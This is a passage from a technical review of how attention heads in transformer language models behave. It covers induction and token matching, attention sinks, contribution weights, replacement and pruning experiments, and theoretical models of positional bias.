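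A test of similarity fits this explanation. Balogh replaced the second copy of a word with tokens whose vectors had a controlled cosine similarity to the word's vector, where 1 means the same direction. Head 5 in layer 0 gave a token at 0.9 only 17 percent of the attention it gives an exact copy, and gave one at 0.5 almost none. Head 11 in layer 1 gave a token at 0.9 half the attention it gives an exact copy. A dot product between queries and keys should fall off gradually like this.

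Balogh reclassified head 0 in layer 3 because, as described earlier, its false positives were no rarer than those of three comparison heads. However, two of those heads, head 5 in layer 5 and head 9 in layer 6, are induction heads according to Wang and colleagues, so they also match tokens. The test partly measures where a head attends when there is nothing to match. A head that falls back on its own position scores near zero, as head 5 in layer 0 does. If the count includes the first token, a head that falls back on that token would score 100 percent however well it matches.

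Other results also suggest that token identity matters to the reclassified head. In the similarity test, its response to a token with similarity 0.9 was about half its response to an exact copy, and it had no false positives at 0.4 or below. On Wikipedia text, it gave copies 15 times as much attention as other tokens. *Weights Read and Write Features* found a component in the head's output weights that is active on repeated names and tokens. This component is among the strongest inputs to a later head that Wang and colleagues had linked to repeated names.

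Wang and colleagues ranked the head among the top three for attention to identical tokens on repeated random tokens, but Balogh ranked it 50th of 144 using a procedure meant to be the same.

The four heads do more than signal that a token has appeared before, since they also improve predictions when nothing repeats. When Balogh replaced their outputs with averages, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 9.3 percent on sentences with repeats and 13.0 percent on those without.

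### Longer matches draw more attention

A repeated "said the" is better evidence that the next word will also repeat than a repeated "the" alone, and heads in Mistral-7B attend more to the token that follows the longer match. Oskin measured this on the same novels as the census, using every earlier occurrence of a token instead of only the latest. The length of a match is the number of consecutive tokens, ending at the query, that also appear immediately before the key. If "said the sergeant" occurs early in a text and "said the" occurs later, "sergeant" follows a two-token match.

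Oskin divides the attention a key receives by the head's average attention to keys at about the same distance, and calls the result "lift". A lift of 1 means the head shows no preference for the matching key. Unlike the selectivity measures used earlier, lift does not increase just because a copy is nearby. The calculation excludes attention sinks.

| | Lift after a match of 1 | 2 | 3 or more | Share of attention | Lift on the copy itself, match of 1 | 2 | 3 or more | Share of attention |
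|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 heads | 1.71 | 3.80 | 4.6 | | 1.72 | 3.80 | 5.6 | |
| Layer 18, head 0 | 20.7 | 176.3 | 147.0 | 51% | 0.6 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 1% |
| Layer 18, head 2 | 15.9 | 79.7 | 86.1 | 31% | 0.7 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 1% |
| Layer 20, head 6 | 7.0 | 52.3 | 66.7 | 16% | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 2% |
| Layer 15, head 21 | 2.1 | 7.9 | 7.5 | 3% | 16.3 | 100.0 | 124.3 | 29% |
| Layer 20, head 23 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 2% | 11.1 | 47.4 | 64.1 | 18% |
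| Layer 22, head 29 | 3.2 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 4% | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1% |

The top row weights each head by its attention mass. The six heads below it are far from typical, because they are among the 13 that Oskin selected on both halves of the novels for reading from earlier copies. In the whole model, 107 heads have a lift of at least 3 after a one-token match. For 101 of them, longer matches increase the lift by a factor of at least 1.5.

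The growth makes sense if keys carry traces of several preceding tokens. Oskin found that a key contains contributions from the token itself and the four before it, with lengths of 4.9 for the token itself and 2.6, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.3 for the earlier ones. Each extra match can then add to the score, and because of the softmax, adding to the score multiplies the weight. Going from one matching token to two multiplies the average lift by 2.2, equivalent to adding about 0.8 to the score. In head 0 of layer 18, the same change multiplies the lift by 8.5, equivalent to adding about 2.1.

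D'Angelo and colleagues describe the same soft preference for longer matches in small trained models. In Mistral-7B, most of the effect comes from the second matching token. Matching tokens beyond the second add little, and in some heads the lift falls slightly. When Oskin measured attention to the copy itself, the heads with strong lift that responded less to longer matches were all in layer 0. This is expected because a first-layer key contains no information about the preceding token.

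A lift can be large while the share of attention stays small, because matches are rare. If a fraction *p* of the keys at some distance follow a match, and their average lift is *L*, then they receive

$$\text{share} = L\,p$$

of the head's attention at that distance. If one key in 100 follows a match, the average lift of 1.71 gives these keys only 1.7 percent. Longer matches are rarer still. If one key in 1,000 follows a two-token match, a lift of 3.80 gives them 0.4 percent, while the 176 of head 0 in layer 18 gives them about 18 percent. Head 29 in layer 22 strongly prefers keys that follow longer matches, but it gives only 4 percent of its attention to keys that follow any match at all.

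Heads also attend from queries that have nothing to match. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* found that induction heads in a small model often attended to the first token when the current one had not appeared before. Such queries add nothing to the induction share, even if the head reliably finds a target when there is one. The lift is therefore better evidence of what a head prefers, while the share better indicates how much of its attention follows that preference.

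### Matching on features instead of tokens

Match length doesn't fully explain which earlier occurrence of a token a head selects. Oskin compared the reader heads' choices with those of a rule that picks the occurrence with the longest match. Among cases where a prediction could be copied from the heads' choice, that prediction was right and the rule's was wrong about a tenth of the time. In roughly four fifths of those cases, the token immediately before the chosen occurrence differed from the one immediately before the query. After "to pay the", for example, the heads attended to "to tell the coach" from the same scene. Both phrases contain "the", but something about the content must determine which earlier "the" the heads select.

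Other heads don't need a matching token. Luger and colleagues used HeadVis, a tool for displaying attention heads, to study the rhyming head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". They split its attention score into contributions from features, which are directions in the model's internal vectors that represent recognisable properties. The largest contribution paired a query feature for a line ending in an "ea" sound with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then raised the probability of a line break. A literal induction head also copies the token it attends to, so the two differ only in the matching step.

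This is still a two-step mechanism, because the key at the line break must carry information about the word before it, in this case its sound rather than the token's identity. Luger and colleagues found similar heads that match words across languages, opposites, items in the same position in two lists, and kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". Induction heads in early layers mostly copied literally, while those in the middle layers made looser matches. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* also distinguishes heads that copy tokens from heads that copy the meanings of whole words, and found the second kind in four open models.

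A single head can match both tokens and features. In head 5 of layer 5 in GPT-2 small, a standard induction head, *Weights Read and Write Features* found one component that responds to names in the query and another that responds to tokens after names in the key. Removing both suppressed the induction pattern. But these two components cannot explain why the second "John" attends to "went", which followed the first "John", rather than to "and", which followed "Mary". Some other part of the head must distinguish the two names.

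Heads selected by Ma and colleagues also find answers that share no words with the question. On a benchmark built to rule out word overlap, their method scored 24 points higher in texts of 8,000 tokens than BM25, a standard search method based on shared words. Matching without shared words may be less reliable at longer distances. Oskin hid an item in a text with three similar ones and asked about it by description. Models usually answered correctly when the item was 1,000 tokens back but almost never when it was 32,000 or 128,000 back, although they could often find it at those distances if the question used the same word as the text.

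The head that attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" selects content that *doesn't* match. The only reference to Zambia before that "a" was the name of the nonprofit Chikumbuso. An earlier head attended from "a" to the name and wrote Zambia-related features into the vector at "a". The later head then combined those features with the Ivory Coast features in its query. As in induction, one head wrote information into a position and another used that information to attend to that position.

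To test the preference for mismatches, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one did not. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. This happens because the head's query and key matrices reverse the similarity between a country and its own cities. Their vectors inside the model are somewhat similar, with an average cosine of 0.17. The matrices turn this into −0.47, while the cosine with foreign cities is close to zero.

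The rule explains only part of the Ivory Coast case. When Luger and colleagues swapped in the 51 other African countries, the median attention to "a" was only 0.27, between 0.87 for Ivory Coast and 0.08 for Zambia. They also found many examples from ordinary text that did not clearly fit the rule. A mask for distant function words could include the attention to "a", but this would classify it as attention to a word with little content, when what mattered was the information about Zambia stored there.

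## Whether the simple patterns do the head's work

An attention weight affects a head's output only by scaling a value vector, so a head can put nearly all of its attention on keys that fit a simple pattern and still get most of its output from other keys. To check for this, researchers have measured how much each key contributes to the output, replaced heads' attention with simpler patterns, and removed heads.

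### From weight to contribution

Suppose that a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a sink with a value vector of length 0.05. The other 0.1 goes to keys outside every simple category, with value vectors of length 1. Multiplying weight by length gives 0.045 for the sink and 0.1 for the other keys, whose share of the total is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 1} = \frac{0.1}{0.145} \approx 0.69$$

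Simple patterns account for 90 percent of this head's attention mass, but the other 10 percent supplies about 69 percent of the head's contribution, measured by summed lengths.

The result depends heavily on the length of the sink's value vector. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) compared this length with the typical value-vector length in the same head. The median ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30 in five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. At a ratio of 0.30, the other keys in the example would supply only 27 percent.

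Summed lengths also ignore direction, although vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how far each key moves the output in the direction it finally takes:

$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i, v_j)$$

Here *v<sub>j</sub>* is the value vector after the head's final matrix and *o<sub>i</sub>* is the output. A key whose value vector points against the output gets a negative contribution. The contributions of all keys add up to 1. In the example, they depend on how the unstructured tenth is arranged:

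| The other 0.1 of the attention | Share by summed lengths | Share by this formula |
|---|---|---|
| One key, perpendicular to the sink | 69% | 83% |
| One key, with a cosine of −0.2 to the sink | 69% | 89% |
| Ten keys with 0.01 each, all perpendicular | 69% | 33% |

In the last row, the ten small vectors add up to a vector of length 0.032, shorter than the sink's 0.045. A diffuse residual can therefore contribute less than the sum of its vectors' lengths suggests.

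Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested four measures of token importance on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They set the value vectors of the highest-scoring tokens, excluding sinks, to zero and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. Raw attention weights were the worst at identifying important tokens. Including the length of the value vector helped, and including its direction helped most. In Llama 3.1 8B, the attention weight alone explained 45 percent of the variance in contribution among tokens after the first, but only 8 percent for the first token.

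A short value vector can still have a function. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the sink's value vector points slightly away from those of other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while the others average about 0.2 with one another. They suggest that the sink cancels a shared direction that many small weights on ordinary tokens would otherwise add to the output. When they shortened the sink's value vector in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose steadily. The effect may be small, since Fu and colleagues found that setting this vector to zero barely reduced performance.

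*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) shows that the same attention pattern can matter in one model and not in another. In models that process both images and text, parts of an image can become sinks. Where every layer can attend to the whole input, these sinks received 29 to 77 percent of the attention within the image but contributed 3 to 16 percent of the output vector's length. Removing their contribution barely changed the output's direction. In Gemma 4, some layers cannot attend to the sink in the text. In those layers, the image sinks have value vectors of ordinary size and affect the output.

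### The key that contributes most

Mudarisov and colleagues also classified heads by contribution instead of attention weight. For each query, they multiplied every key's weight by the length of its value vector and noted which key had the largest product. A head's label is its most frequent winner: the first token, the current token or any other key. These are the results on web text:

| Model | First token ("Mixer") | Current token ("Retriever") | Another key ("Reset") |
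|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.9% | 6.5% | 73.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.1% | 6.0% | 52.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 35.4% | 14.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 50.7% | 17.2% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 60.0% | 11.1% | 28.9% |

On Wikipedia articles, the shares differ by less than five percentage points. The first token is the top contributor in 60 percent of heads in Llama 3.2 1B, which is less often than its attention mass would suggest. Peng and colleagues found that 90 percent of heads give it more than 0.3 of their attention, but they used much shorter texts, which may explain part of the gap.

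A head can get the first-token label even when the first token does not supply most of its output. In the earlier example, the sink's product of 0.045 is smaller than that of a single key with a weight of 0.1, but larger than that of each of three keys with a third of that weight. Together, those three keys' products add up to more than twice the sink's. The "another key" label covers previous tokens, earlier copies and induction targets as well as everything else, so the 73.5 percent for Llama 2 is not a share of unstructured heads.

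### Fixed and average patterns

A replacement test substitutes new attention weights for a head's own and applies them to the value vectors of the current text. If the model performs as well as before, the task didn't require whatever the replacement left out.

In *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) fixed the attention of most heads in the encoder, the half of a translation model that reads the source sentence. In each of its six layers, seven of the eight heads followed a positional rule from the start of training, and the eighth learned its attention as usual. Three of the fixed heads attended only to the current, previous or next token. The other four spread their attention over the tokens further to the left or right, or over the whole sentence with most weight near its start or end.

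The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Encoder heads in each layer | English to German | German to English | Vietnamese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight learned | 25.0 | 31.0 | 26.2 |
| Seven fixed, one learned | 24.6 | 30.6 | 29.2 |
| Eight fixed | 24.6 | 30.6 | 29.0 |
| One learned, no others | 23.9 | 30.2 | 25.0 |

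Fixed attention patterns lowered translation scores between English and German by less than half a point. They improved translation from Vietnamese, for which the model had only 133,000 training sentences. But a model with a single learned head also scored within about a point of the full model, so scores on this test depended little on encoder attention.

Switching off the previous-token pattern in the trained German models lowered the score by about three points, more than switching off any other pattern, while switching off the current-token pattern had almost no effect. The learned head mattered more for ambiguous words. Without it, accuracy at recognising their correct translation fell from 83.4 to 81.6 percent on one test and from 77.2 to 75.7 percent on another. All of these models adapted to the fixed patterns during training, so the results show that a translation model can work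 with such patterns, but not that heads follow them when free to learn.

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, took models that had already learned their attention and replaced each head's attention pattern with its average over many texts, so that the weight between any two positions no longer depended on the tokens there. An average pattern can represent attention to the first token or to a token at a fixed distance, but not attention to repeated tokens, because the copies occur at different positions in different texts.

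The researchers then trained a small classifier on the model's internal vectors for each of six tasks. Across two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, replacing every attention pattern reduced the scores by 8 percent on average, and replacing half of them had little or no effect. However, some of the tasks barely need attention. The results for the smaller RoBERTa model include a control in which all heads output zero. The last column gives the share of the benefit from attention that the average patterns kept, which is only approximate where the scores are close together:

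| Task | Original | Average patterns | All heads zeroed | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Judging grammar | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Recognising paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |

For implication between sentences, the score fell by only 12 percent, but three quarters of what attention contributed was gone.

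Performance fell more when the models had to fill in hidden words, their original training task. The logarithm of perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5, which multiplies perplexity by roughly 3 to 4.5. Hassid and colleagues think the models are too specialised in this task to tolerate changes. They point to ELECTRA, which was trained on a different task and whose performance fell much less, though it was also much worse at filling in words to begin with. They also found that replacing the attention hurt performance more in models with better original scores.

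### Programs that predict attention

Average patterns leave out everything that depends on the text. In June 2026, Hayes, Li and Andreas addressed this by having a language model write short Python programs that predict a head's attention from the text alone.

For each head, they recorded attention patterns on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and kept the largest 2.5 percent of the weights. They put examples of these token pairs and weights into a prompt of about 4,000 tokens and asked the language model to write a program that takes a sentence and returns a full table of attention weights. The program could use standard tools for grammatical analysis but not the model's internal vectors. They scored the program, showed the language model its best and worst predictions, asked for one revision, and kept whichever version did better on new text. This produced 1,664 programs,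 one for each head in four models, for about $150.

Hayes and colleagues then compared each head with all the programs written for the same model and chose the one with the highest overlap, the intersection over union described earlier:

| | GPT-2 small | TinyLlama 1.1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 144 | 704 | 672 |
| Mean overlap, best program from the library | 69% | 74% | 79% |
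| The same, as given in the appendix | 61% | 67% | |
| Mean overlap, program written for the head | 46% | 28% | |

Mean overlaps of 69, 74 and 79 percent correspond to agreement on at most 82, 85 and 88 percent of the attention. For 95.8 percent of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9 percent in TinyLlama, the best program was written for a different head, so the high scores depend on choosing from a large library. In TinyLlama, a program written from a head's own examples usually described it poorly.

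Sinks probably account for much of the overlap. The random and uniform baselines score far lower than the programs, but no baseline always attends to the first token. A one-line rule that did so would score highly on a strong sink head, as in the earlier example. Hayes and colleagues report that programs attending mainly to the first token fit a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads well, and that many high-scoring programs are not particularly complex.

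The overlap is also a different measure from the combined share of first-token, previous-token and identical-token attention, which could be much lower for the same head. The programs can use punctuation, grammar and mixtures of rules, so they may predict attention that these three categories miss.

A simple pattern can also fit a head's attention on one sentence without capturing everything the head does. The paper's example prompt shows head 1 in layer 0 of GPT-2 small on an 11-token sentence with no repeated words, and nearly every token attends almost entirely to itself. A program that always points to the current token would fit this sentence almost perfectly. But Balogh found in tests that when a token repeats, this head gives nearly half of its attention to the earlier copy, which the program would miss.

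### What happens when programs replace heads

Hayes and colleagues next replaced the heads' own weights with the programs' predictions, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by an average of 16 percent across the three models. This is the most favourable case, because it uses the best-predicted heads and the same kind of stories that the programs were written to fit.

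As a control, Hayes and colleagues gave heads programs from a different category. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000 percent within the first 5 to 10 percent of heads replaced. The choice of program therefore matters, but this doesn't show that the right program reproduces useful work. If the example head with 0.9 of its attention on a sink attended entirely to the previous token instead, its output vector would be about ten times as long. A wrong program can therefore do great damage by adding large vectors where the head normally adds almost nothing. The categories also overlap more than they intended, so some of the "wrong" programs may have resembled the right ones.

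Setting the heads' output to zero is a more informative control. In GPT-2 and Llama, zeroing the heads raised perplexity more than replacing them with programs did at every level tested, so the programs preserved something useful. In TinyLlama, the two had indistinguishable effects until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the heads with the highest overlap are largely sinks whose output hardly affects the model's performance.

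This is expected given the short value vectors. A program that sends all of a head's attention to the first token produces an output close to zero, and deleting the head produces exactly zero. Both discard the small share of attention that goes to other tokens. If neither does much harm on a given text, the first-token pattern describes where the attention goes, but the model isn't using that attention to obtain information there. High overlap is therefore weakest as evidence of a head's function when the head's attention is easiest to predict.

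The researchers also tested the models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Programs could replace 30 to 40 percent of heads without a significant loss, and Hayes and colleagues conclude that the programs capture the function of those heads almost completely. But deleting heads gave nearly the same scores as replacing them with programs until about half of the heads were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Many of these heads are evidently unnecessary for the benchmarks, so the scores are weak evidence that the programs capture what the heads do. Each score also comes from 200 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points for accuracies near 50 percent, so a small loss would be hard to detect.

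### Positional patterns after further training

Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, used patterns that depend only on position and let the model continue training after the replacement. They chose the heads with the least variation in attention between texts and approximated each head's average pattern with two lists of numbers, one for the key's position and one for its distance from the query:

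$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha_j + \rho_{i-j}}}{\sum_{l\le i} e^{\alpha_l + \rho_{i-l}}}$$

A large *α* for position 1 produces a first-token pattern, and a large *ρ* for distance 1 produces a previous-token pattern. No values of *α* and *ρ* can produce a token-matching pattern.

In a model with 124 million parameters, replacing a quarter of the heads halfway through training raised the final perplexity by 0.8 percent, and replacing half raised it by 2.5 percent. In a model with a billion parameters, the increases were 0.5 and 2.0 percent. But when the researchers replaced a quarter of the smaller model's heads after training, perplexity rose by 8.2 percent. The 8.2 percent figure better reflects how much the trained model relied on attention that the patterns left out, because replacing heads during training gave the other weights time to adapt.

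Much of the model's adaptation to the replaced heads did not depend on having the right attention pattern. Deleting the same half of the heads, again with further training, raised perplexity by 3.0 percent, compared with about 2.5 percent for replacing them. With a quarter of the heads replaced, patterns built from random positional preferences did only slightly worse than the fitted averages. Fixed patterns made a larger difference in a test of recalling paired items. After training with eight pairs, the model with fixed heads recalled 54 percent of items when tested with 64 pairs, compared with 26 to 29 percent for the ordinary model and two versions with deleted heads.

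The replaced heads also spread their attention more evenly than the other heads in the same layers. They gave 19 percent of it to the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 41 percent for the others, so they were not typical previous-token heads. The selection favours heads with evenly spread attention because their weights are small and can vary only a little. The weights of a head that switches between the previous token and a sink vary much more, even though both of its patterns are simple.

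### Removing inactive and sink heads

The TinyLlama result suggests that a model can do without many of its first-token heads. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for removable heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They compared 12 signs of inactivity, including a large weight on the first token, short value vectors and a short output vector. On each input, they switched off only the heads that looked inactive, and they measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

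When heads were selected by first-token weight, an average of 4.6 percent could be switched off with accuracy staying within 1 percent of the original. Using the best of the other 11 measures for each model raised this to 12.2 percent. That figure is biased upward because the best measure was chosen after seeing the results, but one measure, the head's average output length relative to others in its layer, was best in eight of the 14 models.

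The difference was largest in the OLMo models. In one of them, first-token weight identified 1.5 percent of heads as removable, while output length identified 19.5 percent. Only 15 percent of that model's heads gave the first token more than 7.7 percent of their attention on MMLU questions, so ranking heads by first-token weight soon reached heads that were not first-token sinks. A head can have a short output without attending to the first token, for example by attending to several tokens with short value vectors.

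*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* removed heads permanently, starting with those that gave the most attention to the start token. The table compares average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests with perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. For GSM8K, the share of heads removed was always 12.5 percent:

| Model | Heads removed | Multiple choice | Perplexity | GSM8K, 12.5% removed |
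|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.5% | 64.8% → 64.1% | 10.2 → 11.3 | 39.2% → 26.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.5% | 64.9% → 64.3% | 17.3 → 19.9 | 86.1% → 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25% | 71.6% → 69.4% | 10.2 → 13.6 | 71.5% → 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 67.3% → 63.1% | 7.7 → 20.6 | 49.1% → 44.5% |

Removing the sink heads had little effect on multiple-choice accuracy, but it reduced Qwen3's arithmetic accuracy by almost two thirds and more than doubled Llama's perplexity. A pruning method that ranks components by their weights and activations raised Llama's perplexity less, to 10.8, but left it with a lower multiple-choice score, 57.2 percent. Which parts seem dispensable therefore depends on the test.

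A head that attends to the start token most of the time may still be useful on a few inputs, like the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B. Removing such a head permanently makes the model worse on those inputs, and a test that doesn't include them won't show the loss. Switching heads off only when their output vector has a small norm avoids much of this problem, which may help explain why Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could switch off so many heads in some models.

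First-token attention also doesn't reliably predict how much a single head matters. Mudarisov and colleagues removed heads one at a time and compared the damage with each head's attention to the first token. In Llama 3.2 1B, the rank correlation was −0.50 on web text, so heads with more first-token attention tended to matter less, but it was only −0.13 on Wikipedia articles. In Gemma 7B, removing head 12 in layer 0 raised the average prediction loss by 79.8, while removing any other head raised it by at most 1.7. As one of 448 heads, that head accounts for 0.2 percent of the model's attention mass.

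## What theoretical models assume, and what large shares would show

Mathematical theories of transformers replace learned attention with rules simple enough to analyse. These rules differ between families of theories, so a measured share can be directly relevant to one theory and barely relevant to another.

| Theory | Role of position | Role of the tokens | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction models | First-layer heads each attend at one fixed distance | The second layer matches tokens | Two layers, attention only |
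| RASP programs | Rules such as "one position back" | Rules such as "same token" | Exact steps that work at any text length |
| Length generalisation | A term that depends only on distance and is zero beyond a limit | Unrestricted | Idealised training |
| Position bias | Causal mask and position encoding | Bounded, or nearly constant | Influence added up over many layers |
| Associations learned from text | One learned number per distance | How well one token predicts what follows another | Early training, attention only |

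### Induction with finite scores

D'Angelo and colleagues study sequences in which the last *k* tokens set the probabilities for the next one. Their construction has *k* heads in the first layer and one in the second. The first-layer head for distance *h* gives a score of *δ* to the key *h* tokens back and 0 to all others, and the part of the score that could depend on the tokens is exactly zero. The proof lets *δ* grow without limit, which puts all the weight on one key. With a finite *δ*, the query at position *i* gives that key a weight of

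$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta}+i-1}$$

so a weight of 0.99 at position 1,024 requires a *δ* of about 11.5.

The second-layer head compares the last *k* tokens, ending at the query, with the *k* tokens before each earlier key. Every place where the two agree adds an amount *β* to the key's score. Suppose that *k* is 2 and that the query has 100 keys to choose from:

| Tokens that match | Keys | Attention with *β* = 2 | Attention with *β* = 5 |
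|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 25.9% | 93.9% |
| One | 9 | 31.5% | 5.7% |
| Neither | 90 | 42.6% | 0.4% |

With *β* = 2, the head gives 43 percent of its attention to keys that match nothing, even though it works as the theory describes. This weight is useful when exact matches are rare, because it lets the prediction fall back on shorter contexts and overall token frequencies. An induction mask would also miss some partial matches. If a text contains "said a sergeant" and later "said the", the head gives "sergeant" extra weight because of the shared "said", but the mask leaves it out because it marks only keys that follow an earlier "the".

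In this theory, attention to the start token also has a function. It pulls the prediction toward an even spread over the vocabulary, which has the same effect as adding a few imaginary observations of every token. Suppose there are ten possible tokens, one imaginary observation of each, and five exact matches in the text. If *β* is large, the start token receives 10/15, or 67 percent, of the attention. That is the statistically optimal amount if all sets of next-token probabilities were equally likely beforehand, but it would count as a sink in a measure of first-token attention.

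### Programs and longer inputs

RASP is a programming language for computations that a transformer can carry out. Its "select" step determines which keys each query reads, and its "aggregate" step combines the information at those keys. A program can select keys by rules such as "same token" or "one position back". Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers trained on short inputs also handle longer ones if a short program of this kind solves the task.

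The 2024 framework of Huang and colleagues turns a version of this conjecture into a theorem. In the idealised model they analyse, each attention score is the usual product of query and key plus a positional term *φ*, which must satisfy two conditions:

$$\phi(i,j)=\phi(i+n,\,j+n)\ \text{ for every } n, \qquad \phi(i,j)=0\ \text{ if } i-j>\tau$$

The first condition, translation invariance, makes *φ* depend only on the distance between query and key. The second, locality, makes *φ* zero beyond some distance *τ*. The model can also have ordinary position vectors, but they must repeat after a fixed number of positions. They can therefore distinguish odd positions from even ones, but cannot give every position in a long text its own vector.

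The theorem concerns a learner that fits the task on inputs of up to *n*/2 tokens and chooses a solution with nearly the lowest complexity penalty. If a model of the form above can solve the task at every length, the learner's solutions eventually work on all inputs up to length *n*. One part of the penalty discourages positional interactions between distant tokens, something standard training does not do explicitly. The proof covers models with learned position vectors or none, so it doesn't apply directly to rotary models.

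A head can attend to a match thousands of tokens back even if *φ* is local, because the tokens determine the score wherever *φ* is zero. A head that spreads its attention uniformly also satisfies both conditions, with *φ* equal to zero everywhere. Uniform attention is useful in C-RASP, a variant of RASP whose programs count how many earlier positions have some property. A model could implement such a program without giving the previous token or identical tokens more attention than they would get by chance.

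Conversely, a local rule can produce a small local share. If *φ* is 2 for the previous token and 0 otherwise, and the tokens themselves do not affect the scores, the previous token gets 13 percent of the attention at position 50 but only 0.7 percent at position 1,000. Huang and colleagues avoid this dilution by multiplying every score by the logarithm of the input length, which ordinary attention does not do. With that factor, the last query gives the previous token 98 percent of its attention in a text of 50 tokens and 99.9 percent in one of 1,000.

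### Influence over many layers

Position-bias theories ask how much each input token influences a later one after many layers. They multiply the attention patterns *A* of all *L* layers:

$$P = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

The entry for tokens *i* and *j* adds up the weight of every route from *j* to *i*, with one step per layer.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that under the causal mask, the first token's influence on every token approaches 100 percent as the number of layers grows. Its model has one head per layer and no multilayer perceptrons or residual stream. It places no restriction on the tokens, but it limits the size of the query and key matrices and of the products of value matrices. These limits keep every permitted attention weight above some minimum. Each layer therefore moves a little more influence to the first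 token, which can attend only to itself and so never loses influence to later tokens.

Real models do not show this collapse. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute the discrepancy to the residual stream, which lets each token keep its own vector. They replace *A* in each layer with

$$R = (1-\lambda) I + \lambda A$$

where *I* leaves every token unchanged and *λ* measures the size of the attention output relative to the existing vectors. With three tokens and perfectly even attention, the first token's influence on the third grows as follows:

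| Layers | No residual stream | *λ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 17% |
| 2 | 61% | 32% |
| 3 | 79% | 45% |

No head in this example prefers the first token, so that token can have a large influence over many layers without a large first-token share. With a residual stream, the first token takes over completely only if the sum of the *λ* values would grow without limit as layers were added. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured *λ* in BLOOM, MPT and Falcon models and found that it mostly falls with depth.

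Attention to nearby tokens can also produce influence from farther away. Wu and colleagues analyse a position encoding that lowers the score by *m* for each token of distance. After *t* layers without a residual stream, influence peaks at a distance of about

$$\frac{t}{e^{m}-1}$$

With *m* = 0.5, each step back reduces the weight by 39 percent, so every layer attends mainly to the last few tokens. After 32 layers, however, the combined weight peaks about 49 tokens back. The paper's main result for rotary models assumes that heads use only the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions. The strong previous-token heads described earlier depend on the fastest pairs, so this result doesn't cover them.

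Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their predictions with how much small changes to each input token affected the model's next prediction. In BLOOM 176B, the rank correlation was −0.57 without the residual stream and 0.91 with it. They then added a simple model of how tokens affect the scores, consisting of a constant plus an adjustment for the current token. In BLOOM, this brought the predicted distribution closer to the measured one but lowered the rank correlation to 0.83. In MPT-7B, it lowered the correlation from 0.88 to 0.53 without bringing the distributions closer.

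These predictions use attention averaged over texts and heads. Such averages cannot represent token matching, so the theory is compatible with almost any identical-token share. The theory also overstates the influence of sinks, because the factor *λ* scales a layer's whole attention pattern. A sink that takes half the attention counts for half the layer's mixing, however short its value vector is.

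### Associations learned from real text

The theories so far either build token matching in by hand or leave the tokens' role open. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, instead derive what an attention-only model learns from a given collection of text. Their formulas combine three statistics:

- **Bigrams** record which token tends to come next. For tokens *a* and *b* and a vocabulary of *V* tokens, the value is *P*(*a*)*P*(*b*|*a*) − *P*(*a*)/*V*.
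- **Interchangeability** records which tokens follow the same words, such as "happy" and "sad".
- **Context** records which tokens tend to appear anywhere earlier in the text, such as "pond" before "fish".

In the resulting attention scores, a key scores highly if its token helps predict what comes after the query's token. The score also includes a second term, calculated the same way for each distance. The scores contain no explicit rule for attending to the same token or the previous token. If either pattern develops at this stage, it is because it helps predict the next token in that collection of text.

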